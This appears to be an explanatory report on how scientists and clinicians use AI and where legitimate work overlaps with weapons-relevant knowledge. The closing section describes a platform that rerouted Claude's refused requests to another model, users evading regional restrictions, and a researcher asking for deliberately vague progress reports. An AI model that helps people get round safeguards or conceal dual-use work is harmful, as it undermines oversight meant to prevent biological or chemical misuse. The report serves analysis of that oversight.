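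That figure sounds worse than it is. The routes average 5.5 reactions, so a model that chose the published reaction 58% of the time would match a whole route only about 5% of the time:

0.58^5.5 ≈ 0.05

There are also many ways to make most molecules. When the researchers inspected the predicted routes by hand, they judged many of those that differed from the published ones to be reasonable. The only sure way to know whether a new route works is to try it in a laboratory, and few of these tests include that step.

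### Who uses planners and chatbots?

*AiZynth impact on medicinal chemistry practice at AstraZeneca* (Shields, Howells and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of a synthesis planner in daily use. The company automatically sends every new design to its planner, AiZynthFinder, which analyses more than 5,000 compounds a month. Half of the searches take less than three minutes. Because the searches are automatic, the monthly count measures how many molecules the company designs, not how many routes chemists read.

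About 90 chemists regularly used AiZynthFinder, judging from figures given by Shields and colleagues. They say roughly a third as many, about 30, regularly used a slower tool that suggests one step at a time. They do not report how often chemists accept a proposed route.

In one of seven reported successes, chemists had planned an eight-step synthesis, and the software suggested a two-step route. The laboratory needed three steps. The compound did not bind to its target, but the team learned this much sooner. In another project, a reaction that the software suggested worked well on more than 12 grams of material, but the next step, which people had proposed, could not be scaled up.

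AstraZeneca's own staff chose these cases, so they show that a planner can help but not how often it does. Shields and colleagues also concede that chemists could have found many of the solutions by traditional means. The planner often adds little for routine variations on a known molecule, because chemists already design those with a synthesis in mind. Its common errors include proposing reactions that would occur at the wrong place on a molecule or damage another part of it. New users tend to test it on a molecule they have just made and are disappointed when it proposes a different route, while experienced users look to it for ideas.

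Tu and colleagues report that dozens of chemical and pharmaceutical companies have used or evaluated the synthesis planner ASKCOS. Chemists at Janssen used it to cut a list of 222,000 possible ingredients to 15,700 that looked practical to make.

*3 Strategies for Marketing AI to Scientists*, an early survey by C&EN BrandLab of how chemists use AI, found that in 2024, 75% of chemists used chatbots for work once a month or less, and only 16% thought the tools significantly increased their productivity. These figures are old, and they are also rough because BrandLab helps companies advertise to chemists and gives no sample size.

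Companies have adopted AI quickly since then. Daubenfeld, Hasselbach and Just found in *Artificial Intelligence in the German Chemical and Pharmaceutical Industry* that the share of companies using AI rose from 34% in 2020 to 76% in 2025. Only 57 people completed the 2025 survey, many of them from large companies, and a company counted as a user even if it used AI only for marketing. SelectScience's *New Elsevier survey finds one in three corporate researchers have not yet* (2025) reports that 33% of company researchers across all fields did not yet use AI for work.

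Few chemists seem to use language models to plan syntheses. In *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years of language*, Hocky and White (2026) judge that the models have most affected teaching and writing, and have strongly affected computational chemistry, where people write a lot of code. They call the progress in synthesis promising but, as far as they know, not widely adopted. *Accelerating compound synthesis in drug discovery* (2025) treats "Chemical ChatBots" as a future tool. Both were written before the newest models, so adoption may have grown since.

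None of these surveys directly compares academic and company chemists, but the two groups have different resources. AstraZeneca trains its planner on its own laboratory notebooks and connects it to its chemical stores, so its chemists can see at once which ingredients are available. An academic group can run ASKCOS for free but usually has far fewer private records to train it on. Academic chemists who invent new kinds of reaction probably also gain less from a planner that relies on known reactions.

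### Identifying what the chemist has made

After a synthesis, the chemist has to check that the product is the right molecule and measure its purity. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) produces a spectrum whose peaks show how many hydrogen atoms the molecule has and what surrounds them. Liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) separates the sample into its components and measures the mass of each.

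In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of Claude Opus 5 on NMR and LC-MS data from one routine sample. Claude received the raw instrument files and a short request. It worked on both datasets at once, returning the NMR results in 23 minutes and the LC-MS results in 19. Its hydrogen count for each peak was within 0.08 of the contract laboratory's, and it put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

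The LC-MS file was in an undocumented format. Claude worked out how to read it, then checked its method by reproducing the instrument's totals for all 2,664 scans. In the NMR data, it flagged four broad peaks as coming from hydrogens probably attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It suggested adding heavy water, which makes the peaks of such hydrogens shrink or disappear. The laboratory had already done this. Given the file from that experiment, Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had.

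Anthropic says a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour for this analysis. The time saved may be smaller, because the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on work per NMR spectrum. The laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, but much of that delay probably came from other work in the queue. One sample also can't show how often Claude would make a mistake, especially with an impure or unexpected product. A matching mass doesn't prove a compound's identity either, because this instrument measures mass only to the nearest whole unit, and many different molecules share this one's mass of 504 units.

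### Why drug developers predict toxicity

A molecule that treats a disease may also damage the liver, disturb the heartbeat or alter DNA. Regulators therefore require evidence of safety, usually including animal studies, before a company gives a new drug to people. They don't generally require AI predictions, but companies need them because a laboratory can test a compound only after someone has made it. Predicting harm at the design stage can save months of work, reduce the number of animals used and keep some harmful compounds from reaching volunteers.

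Under ICH M7, an international guideline, drug makers should assess whether impurities could damage DNA. If an impurity has no adequate test data, they can use two complementary computer prediction methods, one based on rules written by experts and one statistical. If neither method predicts a concern, the company usually doesn't have to test that impurity in the laboratory. The choice of synthesis route determines which impurities can remain in the drug. In paracetamol, for example, manufacturers have to keep leftover 4-aminophenol very low because it can harm the kidneys.

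Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs are toxic, and a model correctly flags 80 of them but also flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. If the chemists drop every flagged design, 740 remain, of which 20 are toxic. The toxic share falls from 10% to:

20 / 740 ≈ 2.7%

That is a large improvement, but the remaining compounds still need testing, and the team has lost 180 safe designs, one of which might have been the best drug.

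*Integrating AI into the Drug Discovery Pipeline* (Ghiandoni, 2025) describes an AstraZeneca platform that makes such predictions with more than 400 models and runs almost 500 million calculations a month. The models predict a compound's safety and other properties, such as how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. Training one model on several related measurements raised accuracy by 20% overall across 15 of them and helped most where data were scarce.

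Most of these are specialised models rather than chatbots, but a chemist might still ask a language model to explain a warning or find reports of harm from similar compounds. Those questions can trigger safeguards because developers treat toxicology as dual use.

### Which uses matter most in drug discovery?

Drug chemists design compounds, make them, test them and use the results to design the next ones. Shields and colleagues say that making the compounds is usually the slowest part. Predictions of properties and toxicity may therefore save the most time, because chemists can skip the whole synthesis of any compound they rule out.

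Suppose a team plans to make 100 compounds, each of which takes five working days. If predictions let the team drop 30 of them without losing anything useful, the team saves 150 days. If a planner instead cuts one day from each synthesis, the team saves 100 days. Cutting half an hour of data analysis per compound saves only about six days. This ranking could change for a molecule that is very hard to make, because whether the project goes ahead at all might depend on the planner.

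Documentation saves less time directly, but planners and prediction models learn from the data it supplies. *How Digital Is Chemical Research* (Ortmeyer, Sidorin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 813 mostly academic chemists, largely in Germany, in early 2023 and found that 45% collected some data in non-electronic form, such as handwritten notes or printed spectra. A language model could help turn notes into searchable records if someone checks the quantities and structures. Records of failed reactions would be especially useful because they are what published data most often lack.

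## What do clinicians and public health workers need to know about pathogens and toxins?

Clinicians need to know how a toxin or pathogen harms people, how to recognise it and how to treat it. They don't need to know how to make or spread it to treat patients. The two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate in hospital laboratories and during outbreaks, because staff may have to grow the organism they are studying. Doctors now ask AI many of their questions, and the company behind one medical chatbot says about two-thirds of US physicians use it.

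### How many doctors use AI, and for what?

The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,700 physicians in early 2026 and reports that 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The exact share is a little uncertain because Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* describes the 81% as "awareness or use", and TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72% for what seems to be the same survey.

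O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, lists the most common uses.

| Use | Share of physicians | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 39% | Medical questions |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 30% | Documentation |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 28% | Documentation |
| Chart summaries | 28% | Documentation |
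| Draft replies to patients' messages | 19% | Documentation |
| Translation | 18% | Communication |
| Help with diagnosis | 17% | Medical questions |

That adds up to 105 documentation uses per 100 doctors, compared with 56 for medical questions. The survey covered all "health AI", so help with diagnosis may include software that reads scans.

A model that writes up a patient's visit rarely has to supply facts about a toxin, because the doctor already knows them. But the notes name the toxin, and a classifier that screens text may flag the name.

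For medical questions, the leading service in the United States seems to be OpenEvidence, a chatbot that draws on licensed medical journals. According to NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, the company says that about 650,000 US doctors use it, and that they did so in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. The average is therefore:

27 million / 650,000 ≈ 42 encounters a month

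That is about two each working day. The core service is free to doctors, and drug and device companies pay for it through advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

An older, outside survey found a lower figure. Offcall, a career information service for doctors, surveyed 1,000 physicians in 2025 and found that 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026). Both figures could be right, since OpenEvidence says its use nearly doubled in the six months to May 2026.

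All of these figures describe US physicians. They don't show how often poison-centre staff, laboratory workers or outbreak investigators use language models.

### What each role needs to know

Researchers studied clinicians' questions long before chatbots existed. Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman (2014) combined earlier studies in *Clinical Questions Raised by Clinicians at the Point of Care* and found that clinicians had roughly one question for every two patients. About a third concerned drug treatment, and about a quarter concerned the possible cause of a symptom or test result. Clinicians looked for an answer to 51% of their questions and found one for 78% of those:

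0.51 × 0.78 ≈ 0.40

About 60% of the questions therefore went unanswered, mostly because nobody looked for an answer. A tool that answers within seconds could help because busy people will use it. The New York Times article (Lohr, 2026) describes an overnight emergency shift at Mount Sinai in New York. When a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms, two medical students and a junior doctor were consulting OpenEvidence within seconds.

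The facts people need about pathogens and toxins depend on the decision in front of them.

| Role | Decision | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | What could this be, and what should the patient get first? | Signs, time course, tests, treatments and doses |
| Poison centre | Can this person stay at home? | Harmful dose, expected symptoms, antidotes |
| Hospital laboratory | How should staff handle this sample, and what is in it? | Safety precautions, identification tests, when to call a specialist laboratory |
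| Outbreak team | Who is at risk, and how can the team stop the spread? | Routes of transmission, incubation period, control measures |

Poison centres in the United States handle roughly two million cases of human exposure a year. Most involve ordinary products such as painkillers and cleaning fluids, and in most of them the person never needs to go to hospital. The specialist on the phone needs exact numbers. Suppose a toddler who weighs 12 kilograms has drunk 15 millilitres of paracetamol syrup that contains 32 milligrams per millilitre:

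15 × 32 / 12 = 40 milligrams per kilogram

That dose is well below the level at which poison centres usually send a young child to hospital, which is 75 in the United Kingdom and 200 in the United States. A model's answer that included only the fact that paracetamol can damage the liver would be correct but would send the family to hospital unnecessarily.

In a hospital laboratory, the main risk is that staff will handle a dangerous sample as if it were routine. CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, reports that cases of Andes virus in 2026 led US laboratories to reassess how they handle hantaviruses. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, but Andes virus can also pass from person to person. Staff who ask only about contact with rodents could miss a case.

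An outbreak team uses the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms, to decide how long to follow people who may have caught the disease. For Ebola viruses the longest incubation period is usually taken as 21 days, so the team checks each contact for three weeks. It also needs to know how far it has to reduce transmission. If each patient infects R other people on average, the outbreak will shrink once control measures prevent more than this share of infections:

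1 − 1/R

If R is 2, the team has to prevent more than half of transmissions for the outbreak to shrink. These facts concern how a disease spreads naturally between people and how to interrupt that spread.

### A suspected pesticide poisoning

Suppose an ambulance brings a farm worker to a small hospital. He is sweating, drooling and vomiting. His pupils are tiny, his pulse is slow, his muscles are twitching and his chest sounds wet. A coworker says he was spraying an orchard that morning.

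Doctors need to recognise the signs of organophosphate pesticide poisoning. These pesticides block an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical that nerves use to signal to muscles and glands. Without the enzyme, acetylcholine builds up and the signals don't stop. The glands produce too much fluid, the muscles twitch and then weaken, and the patient can die because the lungs fill with fluid or the breathing muscles fail. Few other illnesses cause this combination of signs, so a patient who develops them after pesticide spraying has probably been poisoned.

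Staff then put on gloves and gowns, because the pesticide can pass through skin. They remove the man's clothes and wash him while others give oxygen and support his breathing.

The main drug is atropine, which blocks the effect of acetylcholine on the glands, lungs and heart. Many protocols give an adult 1 to 3 milligrams first and double the dose every five minutes until the chest is clear and the pulse and blood pressure have recovered. If the doctor starts with 2 milligrams and needs four doses, the total after 15 minutes is:

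2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 milligrams

The exact dose matters because doctors more commonly use atropine for a slow heartbeat, where the usual maximum is 3 milligrams. A doctor who followed that limit from memory could stop at a tenth of what this patient needs. The hospital also has to find out quickly whether it has 30 milligrams.

Atropine doesn't restore muscle strength, so the man may need a ventilator. The doctor may add pralidoxime, a drug that can free the blocked enzyme if he gets it early enough, although trial results conflict on how much it helps. A blood test for the enzyme's activity can confirm the diagnosis, but treatment shouldn't wait for the result. A poison centre can use the name on the pesticide container to advise how long the danger will last. His breathing can fail again one to four days later, so he has to stay under observation even if he seems well.

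The doctor used facts about how the pesticide enters the body, what it does there, how long it acts and what counteracts it. The treatment did not require knowing how to make, concentrate or disperse the pesticide.

An AI safeguard may still flag the conversation as suspicious. Nerve agents, a class of chemical weapon, block the same enzyme as the pesticide, and doctors treat both kinds of poisoning with the same drugs. A question about atropine doses can therefore look like a question about chemical weapons, although the answer would help only the person treating the victim. Knowing that a compound passes through skin would also help an attacker, but that warning is already on the pesticide's label, and withholding it would put the staff who undress the patient at risk.

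### Where the separation fails

Hospital laboratory staff usually find out which antibiotic will work by growing the bacteria from a patient's sample, so they ask about nutrients, temperatures and timing. These questions are harmless for most bacteria, but a few dangerous species could be used in a weapon, and a person making one would also have to grow them.

Laboratories already limit this problem by dividing the work. Staff in an ordinary hospital laboratory test a sample only until they suspect a dangerous organism, then send the sample to a specialist laboratory. Most laboratory staff therefore need to know the warning signs and when to stop testing, and far fewer need detailed advice on culturing these organisms.

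Newer tests can avoid culture. The University of California, San Francisco's *1 genomic test can diagnose nearly any infection* (2024) describes a test its doctors developed that sequences all the genetic material in a patient's spinal fluid and looks for pathogens in it. Questions about such a test are mostly about DNA preparation and software, although the software's output will contain pathogen names and sequences.

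Outbreaks create more overlap between legitimate questions and dangerous ones. In 2026, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, led the World Health Organization to declare an emergency, and at least one company began developing a test. Test developers must show that their product detects the real virus, so they need either the virus itself or a safe substitute, such as a fragment of its genetic material. Vaccine developers may have to grow the pathogen, which is one reason Anthropic treats parts of vaccine research as dual use. People who track an outbreak's genetics may ask whether a new mutation helps the virus spread or resist a drug, and someone who wanted to create such a virus could ask the same question.

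The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that outbreak detection is too reactive because public health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread. It recommends more monitoring of wastewater and air, and more genetic sequencing. If governments follow that advice, more public health workers will routinely handle the sequences of dangerous pathogens. A safeguard that allows only questions about treating patients would then affect a growing number of these workers.

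### How accurate are AI diagnoses?

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and web searches and 22% without references, according to 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), a Korean news report. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

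*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. Each of the 304 cases begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. MAI-DxO makes one language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests that would tell them apart, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor costs and check for errors.

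Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the panel and 81.9% with it, while the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. A doctor who gives an ordinary chatbot the right findings might therefore get much of the benefit.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had been poisoned by hand sanitiser they drank secretly. Used alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered toxins available inside the hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795. Asking about exposure would also identify the pesticide poisoning. But Nori and colleagues chose this example to show the panel working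 well, and they report accuracy only for all 304 cases together, not separately for poisonings or infections.

The comparison also gives the AI an advantage. The physicians in the 2025 version were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, who spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. In practice, they would refer many of these patients to specialists or phone a poison centre.

For urgent infections and poisonings, the larger problem is time. The test scores the final diagnosis and provides results as soon as the system requests them. A real culture can take days, and the doctor has to choose a treatment before then. CZ Biohub's *Machine Learning Enables ‘Almost Perfect’ Diagnosis of an Elusive Global Killer* (2022) describes this problem in sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly without treatment. Doctors often struggle to identify the organism responsible.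 A system could recommend the wrong antibiotic in the first hour and still name the organism correctly later. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to account for delays in test results during acute illness.

The *New England Journal* cases also include no healthy patients and none with minor illnesses, so the study could not measure false alarms. They matter most for rare conditions. Suppose one in 1,000 emergency patients with vomiting and sweating has pesticide poisoning, and a system detects 95% of those cases but also suspects it in 2% of the others. The share of its warnings that are correct would be:

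0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.5%

That would be acceptable if each warning led the doctor to ask about pesticides, but dangerous if the doctor gave large doses of atropine every time.

Other tests of diagnosis show a smaller advantage for AI. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was correct or close in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model received only text, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), so with the farm worker, someone would first have to notice the tiny pupils and describe them. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes another study, in which models were good at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible causes beforehand. That weakness is a concern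 in poisoning, because a doctor who never considers a toxin won't test for it.

The evidence on the chatbots that doctors use is thinner and more disputed. Spichak (2026) reports that OpenEvidence and UpToDate, another clinical reference service, objected to a study of such tools. A founder of OpenEvidence said the test data were contaminated, and UpToDate said the sample was small and impossible to reproduce. None of this research shows whether patients do better. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, concludes that studies comparing AI with physicians do not establish that it is safe or effective in real care. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its recommendations with doctors', according to Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical*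 (2026).

### What a delay or refusal means in urgent care

The harm from an interruption depends on how fast the patient is getting worse. UCSF describes patients with a rare brain infection who deteriorate with each day without a diagnosis. A doctor can usually make up five minutes lost when an AI refuses a question.

A five-minute delay in treatment matters much more for the farm worker, who will have received 14 milligrams of atropine after a quarter of an hour instead of 30 milligrams.

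Anthropic's August 2026 change let Claude Fable 5 answer more clinical questions but still sent toxicology requests to an older, weaker model, and a pesticide poisoning is both clinical and toxicological. This fallback may do no harm, since the treatment is standard and the older model probably knows it. A refusal delays the doctor more, but the doctor at least knows to look elsewhere. The worst response may be a vague answer that recommends atropine "as needed" without saying how quickly to increase the dose, because the doctor may not realise that anything is missing.

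Doctors in rich countries can phone a poison centre at any hour, and they should do so in a case like this whatever the chatbot tells them. Fewer than half of the world's countries have a poison centre, according to the World Health Organization. Pesticide poisoning is most common in poorer farming regions, where a doctor may have nobody to call and may have no reference except what they can look up on their phone.

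## Which capabilities do legitimate research and weapons work share?

Someone developing a biological or chemical weapon would need many of the same skills as a vaccine researcher, toxicologist or drug designer. The overlap is small for writing, statistics and general code, larger for common laboratory techniques, and largest for work on what makes a pathogen or toxin harmful. On rough assumptions, 3% to 6% of US life scientists work in virology or toxicology or have approval to handle dangerous agents. The group would be much larger if it included everyone who designs molecules.

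### Technique and subject

Legitimate work can overlap with weapons work in technique, in subject or in both. A student who copies a harmless gene in bacteria uses a technique that a weapons developer might also need. A doctor treating a nerve agent victim deals with a dangerous subject but doesn't need to know how to make the poison. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Use of AI | Overlap in technique | Overlap in subject | Reason |
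|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, statistics, general code | Little | Rare | All research needs these skills, and they are easy to get elsewhere |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Little | Common | Questions name pathogens and poisons, but the answers help patients |
| Analysis of sequence data | Some | Depends on the organism | The same software reads harmless and dangerous genomes |
| Structure prediction | Some | Depends on the protein | It shows a protein's likely shape but doesn't change the protein |
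| Cloning, cell culture, protein production | Large | Rare | Laboratories everywhere use these methods on harmless material |
| Design of proteins and other molecules | Large | Depends on the target | The same program can design a medicine or something harmful |
| Prediction of toxicity | Large | Common | Knowing which compounds cause harm helps people avoid them or choose them |
| Work on toxins | Large | Complete | Drug research and weapons work may study the same substance |
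| Work on pathogen traits, such as spread, severity and drug resistance | Large | Complete | Knowing what makes a pathogen worse helps people prepare for it or create it |

The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar distinction among biological tools. It is mainly concerned with tools that help people design, engineer or optimise something biological, and less with tools that classify, interpret or check data. The subjects Anthropic treats as dual use (virology, toxicology and molecular design) come from the lower half of the table.

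A project can also move down the table as it develops. The student surveying hospital wastewater starts with statistics and sequence data. If the student finds an unfamiliar gene, the next step may be to put it into laboratory bacteria to see whether it protects them from an antibiotic. This test is routine, but it means making bacteria resistant to a drug.

### Why a task doesn't reveal its purpose

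Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen, learn what makes it harmful, and check that the weakened form stays weak. Someone who wanted the pathogen to stay harmful would need much of the same knowledge.

Research on a snake toxin led to the blood pressure drug captopril. Scientists found that components of the venom block an enzyme that raises blood pressure, and chemists then designed a small molecule that blocks the same enzyme.

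The task still provides some evidence about the person. The odds that someone is an attacker change like this:

odds after seeing the task = odds before × (how often attackers ask for it / how often others ask for it)

If attackers and scientists ask for a task equally often, the ratio is 1 and the request reveals nothing. Suppose instead that one in 100,000 people who ask about biology is an attacker, and that attackers are 50 times as likely as others to ask for a particular task:

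1/100,000 × 50 = 1/2,000

About 1,999 of every 2,000 people who ask for help with that task would still be harmless. A developer might restrict the task anyway, because one successful misuse could be catastrophic, but couldn't reasonably treat the people who ask as suspects.

Asking users about the purpose of their work won't always help, because some may not know it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

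International law also depends on purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine. An investigator applying these rules can look at stocks, budgets and staff, while a language model may have only a few paragraphs of text to go on.

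### Where official definitions draw the line

The World Health Organization uses the term "dual use research of concern" for research that aims at a clear benefit but that someone could easily misapply to do harm. Almost any study of a dangerous pathogen might fit that description, so governments have added narrower criteria.

The 2012 US policy covered research that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, was likely to have one of seven listed effects, and could produce results that someone could directly misuse to cause a serious threat. A 2024 policy was to combine these rules with those on pathogens that scientists have made more capable of causing a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, the White House ordered that the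 policy be revised or replaced.

The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines with a two-part test. The research must aim for, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine
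- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The student's experiment with a resistance gene would meet the third condition on the list, since it makes bacteria resist a drug. It would presumably not meet this second requirement if the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain.

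Research that could only potentially lead to one of these outcomes can still get federal money, but an independent body has to review it first. The line between the two categories is unclear. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a lawyer explains that "potential" means a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, whereas the ban applies to a "substantial risk". Neither term is defined with a number, so two committees could classify the same experiment differently. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work may lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

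The change from lists to outcomes extends the rules to scientists who had little to do with the earlier ones. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. Forty projects were on hold in September, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly, is treatable, and was not on the 2012 list.

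ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a government summary, says the policy is not meant to impede basic research and does not ban medical products that protect against bioterrorism. In the article that 虎嗅网 republished, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The tuberculosis projects support the concern that the policy is too broad, but they don't show what the government intended.

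Under the policy, scientists may use software to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but a proposal to make that agent in a laboratory has to pass the test. AI developers intervene earlier, when someone asks for the design or the knowledge behind it. A protein designer can therefore comply with US funding rules and still trigger a developer's safeguards.

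### How many scientists work in the overlap?

No one seems to have published a count of scientists whose work overlaps with weapons development. The best official figure is the number of people approved to handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most tightly. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 people had this approval at the end of 2024, and 230 organisations were registered.

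If the United States has about 350,000 life scientists, the approved group amounts to:

8,902 / 350,000 ≈ 2.5%

This figure includes some people who aren't scientists, since anyone with access to the agents needs approval. It also includes people who work only on plant or livestock diseases. But it leaves out many others whose work overlaps with weapons development. Neither tuberculosis bacteria nor chikungunya virus is a select agent, and a laboratory can keep small amounts of some regulated toxins without registering.

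Publication shares provide another estimate. Assume that virology accounts for 1% of life science papers and toxicology for 2%, and that scientists in these fields publish about as much as others. Those percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements. They would imply:

0.03 × 350,000 = 10,500 scientists

Some people belong to both groups, so the combined total is between 10,500 and about 19,400, or 3% to 5.5% of life scientists. It would be lowest if everyone with approval were a virologist or toxicologist, and highest if none were. The true overlap could be smaller, because many virologists study viruses that infect only plants or bacteria, and many toxicologists study pollution.

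Molecular design could change the estimate much more. If people who design drugs and proteins made up another 10% of life scientists, the affected share would rise to between 13% and 16%. Whether a developer restricts molecular design may therefore matter more than how it treats virology.

The overlap would account for a smaller share of requests than of scientists, because virologists also write grant reports and fix code. If 5% of life scientists worked in the overlap and one in five of their requests concerned it, those requests would make up 1% of the total. But restrictions would still burden those scientists heavily, because they would apply to the subject they work on every day.

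### Five cases from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. In all five, the scientists had got around the company's regional restrictions, and four of the projects had links to state institutions or state-funded programmes. Anthropic did not name the people, institutions or countries.

| Subject | Who the users appeared to be | What Claude did | Effect of the safeguards |
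|---|---|---|---|
| How chikungunya virus spreads and escapes immunity | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to older, weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A state-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | None |
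| Venom components and their redesign | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a collection and a design process | Little or none |
| Redesign of toxins and work on a viral protein | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with design and progress reports | Little or none |

In the chikungunya case, the request came through an unofficial platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer regarded Claude's refusals as a problem for customers and sent the affected requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. One company's refusal therefore didn't stop the project, though it may have left the researchers with a less capable assistant.

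The bird flu project was at a very early stage. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help, because the researcher was using models that cannot do expert-level biology. The subject is still worrying because the virus kills about half of the people with confirmed infections, though it does not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Understanding how it might start to spread that way could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early.

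The orthopoxvirus proposal aimed to identify genes that the viruses use to disable immune defences, and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus. Anthropic allowed this partly because it focused on weakening the virus. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the aim as helping the viruses dodge immune defences, which is almost the opposite. The confusion is understandable because the same knowledge could be used for either aim.

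The venom researcher was looking for new painkillers and antidepressants, as earlier scientists had found captopril, but the collection also included molecules that can paralyse. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to describe the bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. That looks like concealment, although scientists may also hide details to protect unpublished ideas.

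Much of the help in these cases was with writing, which generally overlaps little with weapons work. But a grant application can contain the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan, so a model that drafts one may be doing much of the scientific planning.

Anthropic calls the users "working scientists" and does not assert that they meant to develop weapons. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya project that the company did not know whether "the research was meant to be weaponised". Klein still considered gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning.

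Outside experts disagreed about how much to infer from the findings. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed them before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to create dangerous pathogens.

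Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He pointed out that the pathogens are current public health threats and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge a project, he would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, the funding source, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. The hidden access could be a sign of secrecy, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best available tools. A second, anonymous expert also considered the cases compatible with legitimate research.

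The published evidence supports Koblentz's caution better than Weber's description. Anthropic may have given its reviewers more information, but it has not publicly identified a weapons programme. Evading regional restrictions is weak evidence of bad intent, because any scientist in a blocked country has to do so to use Claude.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a wider search, which covered 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It identified about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The company did not publish how many were in each group.

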